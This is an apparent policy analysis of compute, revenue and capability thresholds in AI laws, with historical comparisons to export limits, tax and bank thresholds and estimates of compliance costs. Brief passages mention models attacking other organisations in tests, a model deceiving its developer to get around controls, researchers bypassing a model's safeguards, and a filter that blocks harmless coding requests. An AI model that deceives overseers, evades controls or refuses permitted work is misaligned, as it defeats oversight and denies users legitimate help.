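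Borak reported that more than thirty companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. The Commission confirmed the number on September 1 but withheld the companies' names, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Later, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the recipients. Both had admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests.

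The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. Developers of some of the most advanced models received requests about safety and security. The other set went to more than thirty companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If that is right, these companies are mostly lower-tier providers that were behind on their obligations. The total number of covered providers must be higher, because companies that had already published a summary would not have received the second kind of request.

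The number of companies with these duties could be a good deal higher, because a new regulator writes first to the companies it has heard of. A small firm that trained a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and sells it to a few hospitals might have the same duties without the firm or the regulator noticing. Even so, the requests suggest that the Act's duties on models reached dozens of companies in 2026, or perhaps a few hundred, out of the very large number that sell software. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

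The Act does reach ordinary software through other duties, which depend on what a product does. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are not human, and AI-generated content has had to carry machine-readable marks. The seller of the accounting program may have to make sure that its reminder letters are marked, whichever model wrote them. While preparing its proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would have no duties at all, but that was before chatbots became a common feature of software.

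### California's lower tier

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its 10^26 threshold has no condition on revenue, staff or spending, so a start-up that trains a model above it is a frontier developer on the same terms as Google. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) together give the duties of a frontier developer of any size:

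- When it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
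- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, though there is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.
- It must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, and it must tell those staff about their rights.

The National Law Review also lists an internal whistleblower channel among the duties of all frontier developers. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, describes it as a duty of large frontier developers only.

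These duties are light. A developer can include the transparency report in the document it would normally publish with a model, and most small teams could write it in a day. Critical safety incidents should be rare, since nearly every kind involves a death, an injury or very large losses. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A small developer may struggle to detect that, but it has to report the incident only after discovering it.

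Small frontier developers also face lighter penalties. According to the National Law Review, the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers. A small one that failed to publish its report would break the law but not face that fine, although its safety staff could sue it for retaliation.

This is the tier that can spread, because cheaper hardware alone can bring new companies into it. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million at the start and hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, they cost about $7 million after ten years and $2 million after fifteen. At $7 million, a mid-sized company with an unusual need for its own model could become a frontier developer, though an accounting firm probably still wouldn't. So the critics are right that nothing in SB 53 keeps small companies out, but the law as it stands would require very little of those that came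 in.

### The revenue tier

A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also give the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

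Cheaper computing can't bring a small company into this tier. Inflation could, though very slowly, because the definition doesn't adjust the $500 million figure for it. At 3% inflation, $500 million would be worth about $320 million in today's money after fifteen years. That would bring in some medium-sized companies, but only if they also trained a frontier model.

An earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million. According to the committee's analysis, legislators raised it to answer the bill's opponents, and they also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Another concession from the same period matters more for how coverage will change. The earlier version let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators replaced this power with a yearly report that only makes recommendations. Companies had reason to fear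 that the Attorney General could extend the law to them, but the Attorney General could also have raised a threshold that had come to cover too many developers.

### A yearly review without the power to act

California's Department of Technology must deliver its first report on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027. The report must recommend whether and how to update them so that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier, "frontier developer" to developers at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers. These instructions would satisfy most critics. If the legislature always followed such advice, the law would work much like a threshold set relative to the frontier.

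The legislature doesn't have to follow it, or even vote on it. A bill to change the definition would have to get through both houses and past the governor, and companies, unions and safety groups would all try to add something to it. A bill that only raised a number might pass easily, but a legislator who introduced one could not be sure that others wouldn't use it to change the law's duties too.

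The department also has reason to be cautious in its recommendations, because the statute requires it to consider whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute and revenue meet these criteria better than capability tests do. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

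The legislature's findings include reasons both for and against raising the threshold. In one, the legislature writes of following the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which is a reason to raise the threshold as models improve. In another, it warns that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. A legislator could quote this second finding to support leaving the number alone and letting coverage grow.

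In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026), Ziosi and colleagues say that one of California's choices at the start of implementation is which companies the policy should cover. They expect these early choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Nobody can say whether California's yearly review will work better than the Commission's open-ended power until the first report is out and the legislature has responded to it.

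### One number in several laws

New York's March 2026 amendments replaced the RAISE Act's definition with California's. According to Maldonado, Illinois SB 315 and the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, also match California's definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

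A shared definition is convenient for developers, who can check one number instead of four. It also means the laws will become outdated at the same time. When a company's model passes 10^26 operations, the company meets the compute test in all three states. Each state wrote the number into a statute, so ordinarily only its legislature could change it. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 and the others didn't, a developer whose largest model used 3 × 10^26 operations would be free of SB 53 but would still have duties in New York and Illinois. Maldonado expects the definitions to diverge over time, and they could easily do so in this way.

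A federal law could end the divergence, but the growth might continue. If Congress passed the draft with its 10^26 threshold, California's department would have to favor the same figure, and a number that first appeared in President Biden's 2023 order would become harder to change. Maldonado says the draft copies California's definition. She wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop one based on capabilities and keep it up to date.

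### A classified threshold for cyber capabilities

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 instead sets up a voluntary scheme. Developers of a "covered frontier model" can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, compared with 90 days in an earlier plan. The order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, it followed the arrival of models that could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

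Several agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, had 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and deciding which ones are covered. The director of the NSA makes the final decision. This is a capability threshold, so a model's compute and its developer's revenue make no difference. A small specialised model that is very good at breaking into computers could qualify even if a much larger one with poor hacking skills did not. At least for cyberattacks, this addresses Governor Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 better than any compute threshold could.

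The order also has the weakness of every capability threshold, which is that more developers can reach a fixed level over time. If the agencies set the threshold at what the best models could do in June 2026 and left it there, developers of open-weight models would reach it in roughly four to seven months, going by the recent lag in cyber skills. At the middle rates of improvement in algorithms and hardware, an ability that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.7 million after three years. The order would then apply to any developer that could raise a couple of million dollars, and the agencies would have a long queue of models to examine.

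The scheme would have little effect on those developers while it stays voluntary. The Mondaq summary warns that refusing may become difficult in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials. That pressure is probably strongest on the leading laboratories, which depend on good relations with the government, and weak on a ten-person company. If Congress later made early access compulsory without changing the test, the ten-person company would be legally required to give it.

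The agencies have a practical reason to raise the pass mark. Early access gives defenders a head start, but once anyone can download a model with the same skills, 30 days of early access to another such model helps defenders very little. The agencies have to maintain the test as well as create it, so they can raise the mark without asking a legislature.

If a classified test decided which models the law covers, hardly anyone outside the government could tell whether coverage had grown, because there would be no public number to point to. Such a test also fails two of California's criteria, because a developer can't work out before training whether its model will be covered, and outsiders can't verify the result.

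## What happened to earlier fixed thresholds?

The AI laws are too new for us to know whether anyone will update their thresholds in time. Three other American thresholds have a longer record: the limit on the speed of computers that companies could freely export, the threshold for a tax meant for a few rich households, and the asset threshold for stricter bank supervision. Congress or the president corrected each of them, after delays of a few months to four decades.

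### The limit on exported computers

Fast computers can help design weapons and break codes, so in the 1990s American companies needed a licence to sell them to many countries. The government rated each machine by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report from Congress's research service (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), gives the limit as 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994. From January 1996, the limit depended on the destination and the buyer. For about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, exporters needed a licence to sell machines above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers and above 7,000 to civilian ones.

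In 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China without a licence. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they sold any machine above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to a civilian buyer in fifty countries, including Russia and China. The president could raise that figure, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

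Personal computers reached the limit in 1999. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, listed the chips on sale that October in *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999). AMD's 700 MHz Athlon was rated at 2,130 MTOPS and Motorola's 400 MHz G4 at 2,469, both above the limit. Intel's fastest Pentium III was below it at 1,710, but a machine with two of them reached 3,177. An American company could therefore have to tell the government before selling an ordinary desktop computer to an office in Tel Aviv.

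Officials had expected this. At a July 1999 briefing (White House, 1999), they said it was "simply not practical" to control machines below 6,500 MTOPS, and gave ordinary business servers from IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Compaq as examples. The president raised the civilian licence limit at once, but the notification figure could not change until a six-month congressional waiting period had passed. The Athlon and the G4 were on sale before it ended.

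| Increase announced | Licence needed above (civilian buyers) | Notification needed above | New notification figure in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS | About February 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

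The later waits are shorter because Congress cut the period to 60 days in October 2000. The administration had asked for one month.

Starting in 1999, officials based each limit on forecasts. The White House (2000) wanted a policy that would last at least six months, and the August 2000 limit of 28,000 was just above the 26,000 that the industry expected from eight-processor servers early the next year. Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold, roughly doubling each year, though by the end it applied to fewer countries. The government left the 1996 limits unchanged for three and a half years, but after that it kept up with the industry, so the critics' fifth premise was wrong about the main limit.

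### What exporters faced in the meantime

For most exporters, the old limit meant a short delay. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) counts 938 notifications between February 1998 and March 1999. Officials had ten days to object, and they let 828 sales go ahead without a licence. They demanded licence applications for 101 and sent back 9 incomplete notifications. Of the 101 applications, they approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Some exporters withdrew their applications and shipped a machine below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

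The Commerce Department had more trouble than the exporters. Congress had also told it to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery, and in the first year it checked 104 out of 390. Nearly two-thirds of the unchecked computers were in China, mainly because China had not allowed such visits until June 1998 and then allowed them only on agreed terms. By January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700 inspections. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that an official told Congress some of these inspections were for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled. An outdated threshold can easily leave a regulator with a duty to inspect machines that are no longer a concern.

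### The numbers nobody was watching

The Commerce Department raised its main limits often but neglected some of the others. One rule required notice to Congress before a licence could go to sensitive buyers in countries that the US considered supporters of terrorism. The rule exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less, but the exemption had no effect after the main limit rose past 500 in 1998. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that it had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure, and removed it that year.

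Another limit, for exports to the same group of countries, was 6 MTOPS, about the speed of a mid-1980s Intel 386 chip. In 2006 the bureau converted the figure into new units without raising it, so it covered practically every computer on sale. Critics of AI thresholds predict this outcome, but the case is weaker evidence than it looks because several of these countries were under near-total embargoes, and officials had little reason to want fewer computers covered.

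### Ten years to replace the measure

Changing the measure took far longer than changing the number. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, and GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) explained why. Buyers could link uncontrolled computers into clusters, some of which had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. The rating also depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and did not account for how fast the machine could fetch data from memory.

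In December 2005 the forty countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to replace MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. The US adopted it in April 2006. The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic, which matters most for scientific work, whereas MTOPS also counted the simpler operations that cheap chips perform for sound and video. It multiplies a processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor (a specialised design that applies one instruction to many numbers at once) and by 0.3 if it isn't. The new limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second allowed ordinary processors to reach 2.5 trillion before weighting, but vector processors only about 0.83 trillion.

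By then the controls led to few licence applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to cut applications for these computers by about 90%, or by six in six months.

The new limit also went out of date. In December 2009, the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise it, and the president's report on the change reached Congress in February 2011, according to a rule reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

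Legislators could face the same problem with training compute. Replacing 10^26 with 10^27 in a statute is a small edit, but a higher number won't help if developers get more of a model's ability from distillation or from the computing it does while answering. Several governments would then have to agree on something else to measure.

### The danger did not go away

The export limits rose quickly partly because the government stopped basing them on how dangerous the computers were. In a 1999 report to Congress, the president conceded that computers at every speed had significant military uses, but justified the higher limits by saying that such machines were too common to control. GAO objected that the report omitted the legally required assessment of how those uses would affect national security, and that it overstated the strength of foreign competition.

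The next year GAO found that a government-sponsored study had listed 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report defending that limit discussed 22 of them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) asked for more thorough analysis of the 2002 increase, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found the case for the new threshold incomplete.

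There was still a good argument for raising the limits. An export control can't keep a machine away from someone once it is widely sold in shops. A weapons programme also needed more than a fast computer. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion takes data from real tests, which governments guard closely.

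### A tax on the rich that reached the middle class

The alternative minimum tax is a good American example of what happens when only a legislature can change a threshold. In 1969 the Treasury Secretary told Congress that 155 households with incomes above $200,000 had recently paid no federal income tax. Congress passed a minimum tax that year and later reworked it into the alternative minimum tax. Taxpayers calculate their tax a second time, with fewer deductions and a large exemption, and pay whichever amount is higher.

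Congress linked the ordinary tax brackets to inflation from 1985 but left the minimum tax exemption in fixed dollars. As incomes rose with prices, more families owed the minimum tax. The tax cuts of 2001 made this worse by lowering ordinary tax bills, which made the minimum tax bill more likely to be the higher of the two. About 20,000 taxpayers owed the minimum tax in 1970, about a million in 1999, and about four million in 2011. Many of the newcomers were well-off families with several children in high-tax states, and few were the tax avoiders Congress had in mind.

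Congress knew about the problem. From 2001 it raised the alternative minimum tax exemption temporarily, usually for a year or two at a time. The increase for 2007 came so late in December that the IRS had to delay processing some returns until February. The American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012, which President Obama signed on January 2, 2013, made the correction permanent. It raised the exemption for 2012, although that tax year had already ended, and linked it to inflation from then on. Without the act, around thirty million taxpayers would have owed the tax for 2012.

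Critics can point to a threshold that stayed out of date for 43 years. Defenders can reply that the temporary increases mostly worked, since even when the tax reached four million taxpayers, they were only about 3% of the total. Part of the delay also came from official budget forecasts, which counted the money that the outdated exemption would bring in, so each year of waiting made a permanent correction look more expensive. AI thresholds don't have this problem, because raising a compute threshold costs the treasury almost nothing.

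### The $50 billion bank

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, including regular stress tests and plans for their own orderly failure. This covered about three dozen companies. Some were regional banks a fortieth the size of the largest, so the threshold was arguably too low from the start. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank supervision, suggested raising it to $100 billion in 2014. In May 2018, Congress raised it to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion.

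Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's own review put much of the blame on the bank's managers, but it also found that the lighter approach to such banks after 2018 had impeded supervision. Legislators had waited eight years to raise a threshold that was too low, and they may then have raised it too far.

### How AI thresholds differ

The length of the delay depended mostly on who could change the number. The president raised licence limits within weeks of deciding to, but increases took two to seven months when he had to notify Congress. When Congress had to pass a law, changing the bank threshold took eight years and changing the tax exemption took 43. Based on this record, the compute thresholds written into American state laws are the most likely to become outdated, and the EU's, which the Commission can change by delegated act,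 should stay more current.

The Commission's slowness so far suggests that the power to update a threshold isn't enough. American computer makers were losing time and some sales to every outdated limit, and they lobbied hard for each increase. An AI threshold may lack such advocates, because raising it would exempt developers behind the frontier, while the largest companies would stay covered and gain little.

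A delay in raising a threshold does more harm when the measured quantity grows faster. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by four to five times a year, so a threshold meant to stay at the frontier would have to rise about twice as fast as the export limit did. Small companies approach a fixed compute threshold much more slowly because they depend on hardware getting cheaper. After a delay as long as the one for banks, a training run that initially cost $100 million would still cost about $12 million.

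A fixed capability threshold leaves much less time. With algorithms also improving by a factor of three a year, the cost of the final training run would fall from the same $100 million to about $1,900 in eight years. At that rate, it would fall by about a fifth even in the two months that Congress finally settled on for computers.

Wide availability also affects the reason for each rule differently. Once anyone could buy a fast computer, restricting its export protected nobody, so the government could raise the limit without deciding whether the machine was still dangerous. A duty to test a model or report an incident can still be useful when a hundred companies train similar models. Legislators who want to raise an AI threshold will therefore have to decide whether the models they would exempt are still dangerous, which the presidents who raised the export limits did not have to do. If they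 decide wrongly, they could contribute to a failure like Silicon Valley Bank's.

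## What would wider coverage cost, and who would pay?

When legislators leave a threshold low for fear of exempting a dangerous model, developers of harmless models must also pay to comply. Maldonado calls this cost a "compliance tax". How much each developer pays depends mainly on how heavy the law's duties are. Most published estimates of this cost come from people who have taken a side in the debate.

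### The price of light duties

A small developer that came under California's law would have to publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and protect staff who raise concerns. California allows 15 days to report an incident, but Illinois allows only 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). New York's limit is also 72 hours, and the state collects corporate information from developers through a registration programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A team of six may find a 72-hour deadline harder to meet than the paperwork, because somebody has to be able to recognise an incident and report it even over a holiday weekend.

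The closest thing to an official cost estimate comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's executive order. Companies with very large models or computing clusters would have had to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for at most 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, divides this total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. That would cost each company about $19,000 a year at the blended wage of $56.40 an hour that California's economists use for similar work, or $49,000 with outside consultants at $148 an hour.

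Dividing by 15 gives the lowest possible figure per company. If five companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend 1,000. Three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even her lower figure would pay for about 3,850 hours of consultants' time, or nearly two people working full time for a year, which seems high for four reports.

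Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play the compliance officer of a covered company. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He concludes that official estimates are probably too low, but for this rule only Claude's answer supports him. A 2018 review he cites gives a better reason to doubt official estimates. In it, Congress's auditors found that some official paperwork estimates were far too high and others far too low.

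None of these figures fits exactly, but $50,000 a year is probably a generous allowance for California's light duties, which don't include quarterly reports.

### The price of heavy duties

Heavy duties include risk evaluations, a safety framework and protection against model theft. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois also requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

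The most detailed estimate comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo in which The Future Society, a non-profit, also called for stricter rules. The estimate covers the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the toughest version then under negotiation.

| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal evaluations | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
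| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1.41 million |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The cost estimate for internal evaluations assumes five extra staff on San Francisco salaries. They would work for three months on the smallest model, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. The Future Society calls the total costs "negligible".

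The totals look reasonable, but the percentages are misleading for a small developer. The €61 million investment in the smallest model includes €41 million for a year's wages, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. Most of the rest is for chips and other hardware. A newcomer with twenty employees and rented chips would spend far less. At Jack Clark's price, it could rent 10^24 FLOP for $700,000 to $1 million, so complying would cost about as much as training the model.

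Rinehart, a critic of New York's RAISE Act, used chatbots to estimate how much work the law would require in the first year. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* gives the result as 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or $60,000 to $416,000 at the same two wage rates. The Future Society, which campaigns for stricter rules in Europe, had a higher estimate, probably because it included months of model testing. Neither estimate includes a separate cost for securing a model against theft, which could be expensive.

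Other opponents offer no figures. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that compliance takes money and people away from a start-up's product and leaves the market more concentrated. They work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in such start-ups. They write of start-ups having to hire "thousands of lawyers", while the estimates above come to a handful of people at most, but their general point about small companies is right.

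### The same duties on a $100 million run and a $1 million run

At the middle rates of progress, a $1 million training run can match the ability of today's $100 million run after about three years and five months. If the law's duties cost the same each year in both cases, they cost 100 times as much relative to the price of the $1 million run.

| Yearly cost of compliance | Share of a $100 million run | Share of a $1 million run |
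| --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 (light duties) | 0.05% | 5% |
| $400,000 (high estimate for the RAISE Act) | 0.4% | 40% |
| $1 million (heavy duties) | 1% | 100% |

Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of a model's total cost comes before the final training run, in research, data and failed attempts. They use this to argue that a $100 million cost threshold would cover start-ups, but it would also make compliance a smaller share of a developer's spending. If the $1 million run is the end of a $10 million project, heavy duties add 10% a year instead of 100%. For the larger developer they would add 0.1%, so the burden relative to spending would still be a hundred times greater for the small one.

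A developer has no financial reason to train a model if compliance would cost more than the profit it otherwise expects. Suppose the owners of the $10 million project expect a profit of 15%, or $1.5 million, over the two years the model is on sale. If light duties cost them $100,000, they would probably go ahead. If heavy duties cost $2 million, they would lose money and do better to build on somebody else's model. A developer expecting the same margin on a $1 billion project would make $150 million, so a $2 million compliance bill wouldn't change its decision.

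Under the American state laws, this small developer would never face the heavy duties, because they apply only above $500 million in revenue. It could face heavy duties in Europe, where the systemic-risk tier applies regardless of company size. Better hardware alone would cut Clark's price for a run of 10^25 FLOP to roughly $1.5–2.1 million in six years.

Large developers can pass the cost on to their customers. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $2 million a year is 0.4% of revenue. If it raised all its prices by that much, an accounting firm that spends $2,000 a year on its reminder letters would pay $8 more. A small developer that competes with it can't raise its prices by 10% without losing customers, so its investors would have to pay most of the cost.

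### Apps under Europe's privacy law

The best-known evidence on how a fixed cost affects small software makers comes from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applies to apps that handle the personal data of people in the EU, including apps made by one person. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

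They then modeled how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch one, and compared the long-run market with and without the law. With the law, app use and the benefit to consumers were both about a third lower. The loss is this large because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so if developers launch half as many, some of the missing ones would have been hits.

This is serious evidence that a modest fixed cost can keep many small developers out of a market. The effect of the GDPR itself is harder to isolate, because the law affected the whole store at once, leaving no unaffected apps for comparison, and Google was also changing its own requirements for apps in those years. The study doesn't put a value on the privacy that users gained.

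The study is a much better comparison for the critics' alarming scenario than for the AI threshold laws in force. An app can cost almost nothing to make, so a few thousand dollars of legal work may be more than it will ever earn, whereas anyone who trains a model with 10^26 operations has already spent millions. The GDPR also applies directly to products, while threshold laws mostly place no duties on a product's seller. Among these laws, the closest parallel is Europe's lowest tier, which a university spin-off could enter with a $100,000 training run.

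California's privacy rules show how a duty that is cheap for one company becomes expensive when it applies to many. Economists working for the state estimated that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours and cost about $6,800. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one, the first year would cost $354 million, according to Rinehart. Epoch AI projects that 235 models will exceed 10^26 operations of training compute by 2030. If heavy AI duties cost $1 million per model, the total would be $235 million. On these figures, a light duty that reached ordinary software companies would cost more in total than a heavy duty on every large model.

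### The regulator's time

Taxpayers also pay, since officials have to read the reports and investigate violations. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 described the cost of enforcing the bill's whistleblower rules as unknown "but potentially significant".

Staff time is a tighter limit than money when a regulator has to check developers' evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses requiring developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The paper argues that reviews are likely to be "more prompt and thorough" if the rule covers only a few developers.

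The Future Society assumes that five people would spend about five months evaluating a 10^26 model, which is roughly 2.2 years of one person's work. A regulator that did this for the 15 or so new models a year that Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier would need about 33 evaluators. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from 80 in 2028 to 235 in 2030, or by about 78 a year, and evaluating all of those would take more than 170 people. The EU's AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers, policy specialists and administrators.

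A wider law can protect people less than a narrower one, even though it covers every model the narrower one does. Suppose a regulator can do 20 full reviews a year. If the law covers 15 new models that year, the regulator can review them all. If it covers 78 and the regulator chooses which to review at random, a dangerous model has about a 74% chance of going unreviewed.

A sensible regulator would review the models that look most worrying, though, rather than choosing at random. It could find them by reading the short reports from all 78 developers, including some models it wouldn't have heard of under a narrower law. Wide coverage does the most damage when legislators also require equal attention to everything covered, as Congress did when it ordered officials to inspect every exported computer above an outdated limit.

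### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government can also disrupt products by acting against the model they depend on. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, it received a government order to keep both from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

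The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) counts two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while The Next Web has "roughly three-week" in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The dates give between eighteen and nineteen days. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier, after the government approved this on June 26.

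The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The act has no compute threshold, so a higher threshold in an AI safety law would not have prevented the suspension.

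Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders had little to check the claim against. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suspected the administration of punishing the company after an earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

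Customers lost Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 but kept Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few companies can have built much that depended on it. But National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that products that automatically switch to the newest model might stop working, and advised companies to find every program that called either suspended model. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report that relies partly on forum posts, says that Anthropic offered partial refunds only to subscribers who had bought or upgraded a plan between June 9 and 14, and that some Americans were still waiting for their money.

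Fable 5 also returned with a stricter filter, which Anthropic says blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead.

If a product couldn't switch models, an interruption like this would cost its maker far more than higher prices would. A company with $10 million in yearly sales takes in about $500,000 in eighteen days, while a supplier's compliance costs might add a few dollars to its bill. The accounting firm could protect itself by making sure its program works with a second model.

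Critics can cite the episode as a case of officials stopping a widely used product over what may have been a minor flaw. Defenders can reply that this happens without a proper law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the seriousness of the flaw, but according to Kahn it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process.

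### What the duties could buy

The main benefit of the rules is avoiding a disaster. Suppose 200 covered models each cost $1 million a year in compliance, or $200 million altogether. If the only danger were a loss of $1 billion, about the smallest that these laws treat as catastrophic, the rules would have to reduce its yearly probability by 20 percentage points to pay for themselves, and it is hard to believe they would reduce it that much. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.2 points would be enough. With light duties costing $50,000 per model, the required reductions would fall to 1 point and 0.01 points.

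Nobody knows these probabilities well, but the calculation shows why the same duties may be worth imposing on some models and not others. Most of the benefit probably comes from regulating the first models with a new ability. To justify their cost, heavy duties on the hundredth similar model would have to prevent another $1 million of expected harm every year, which is doubtful.

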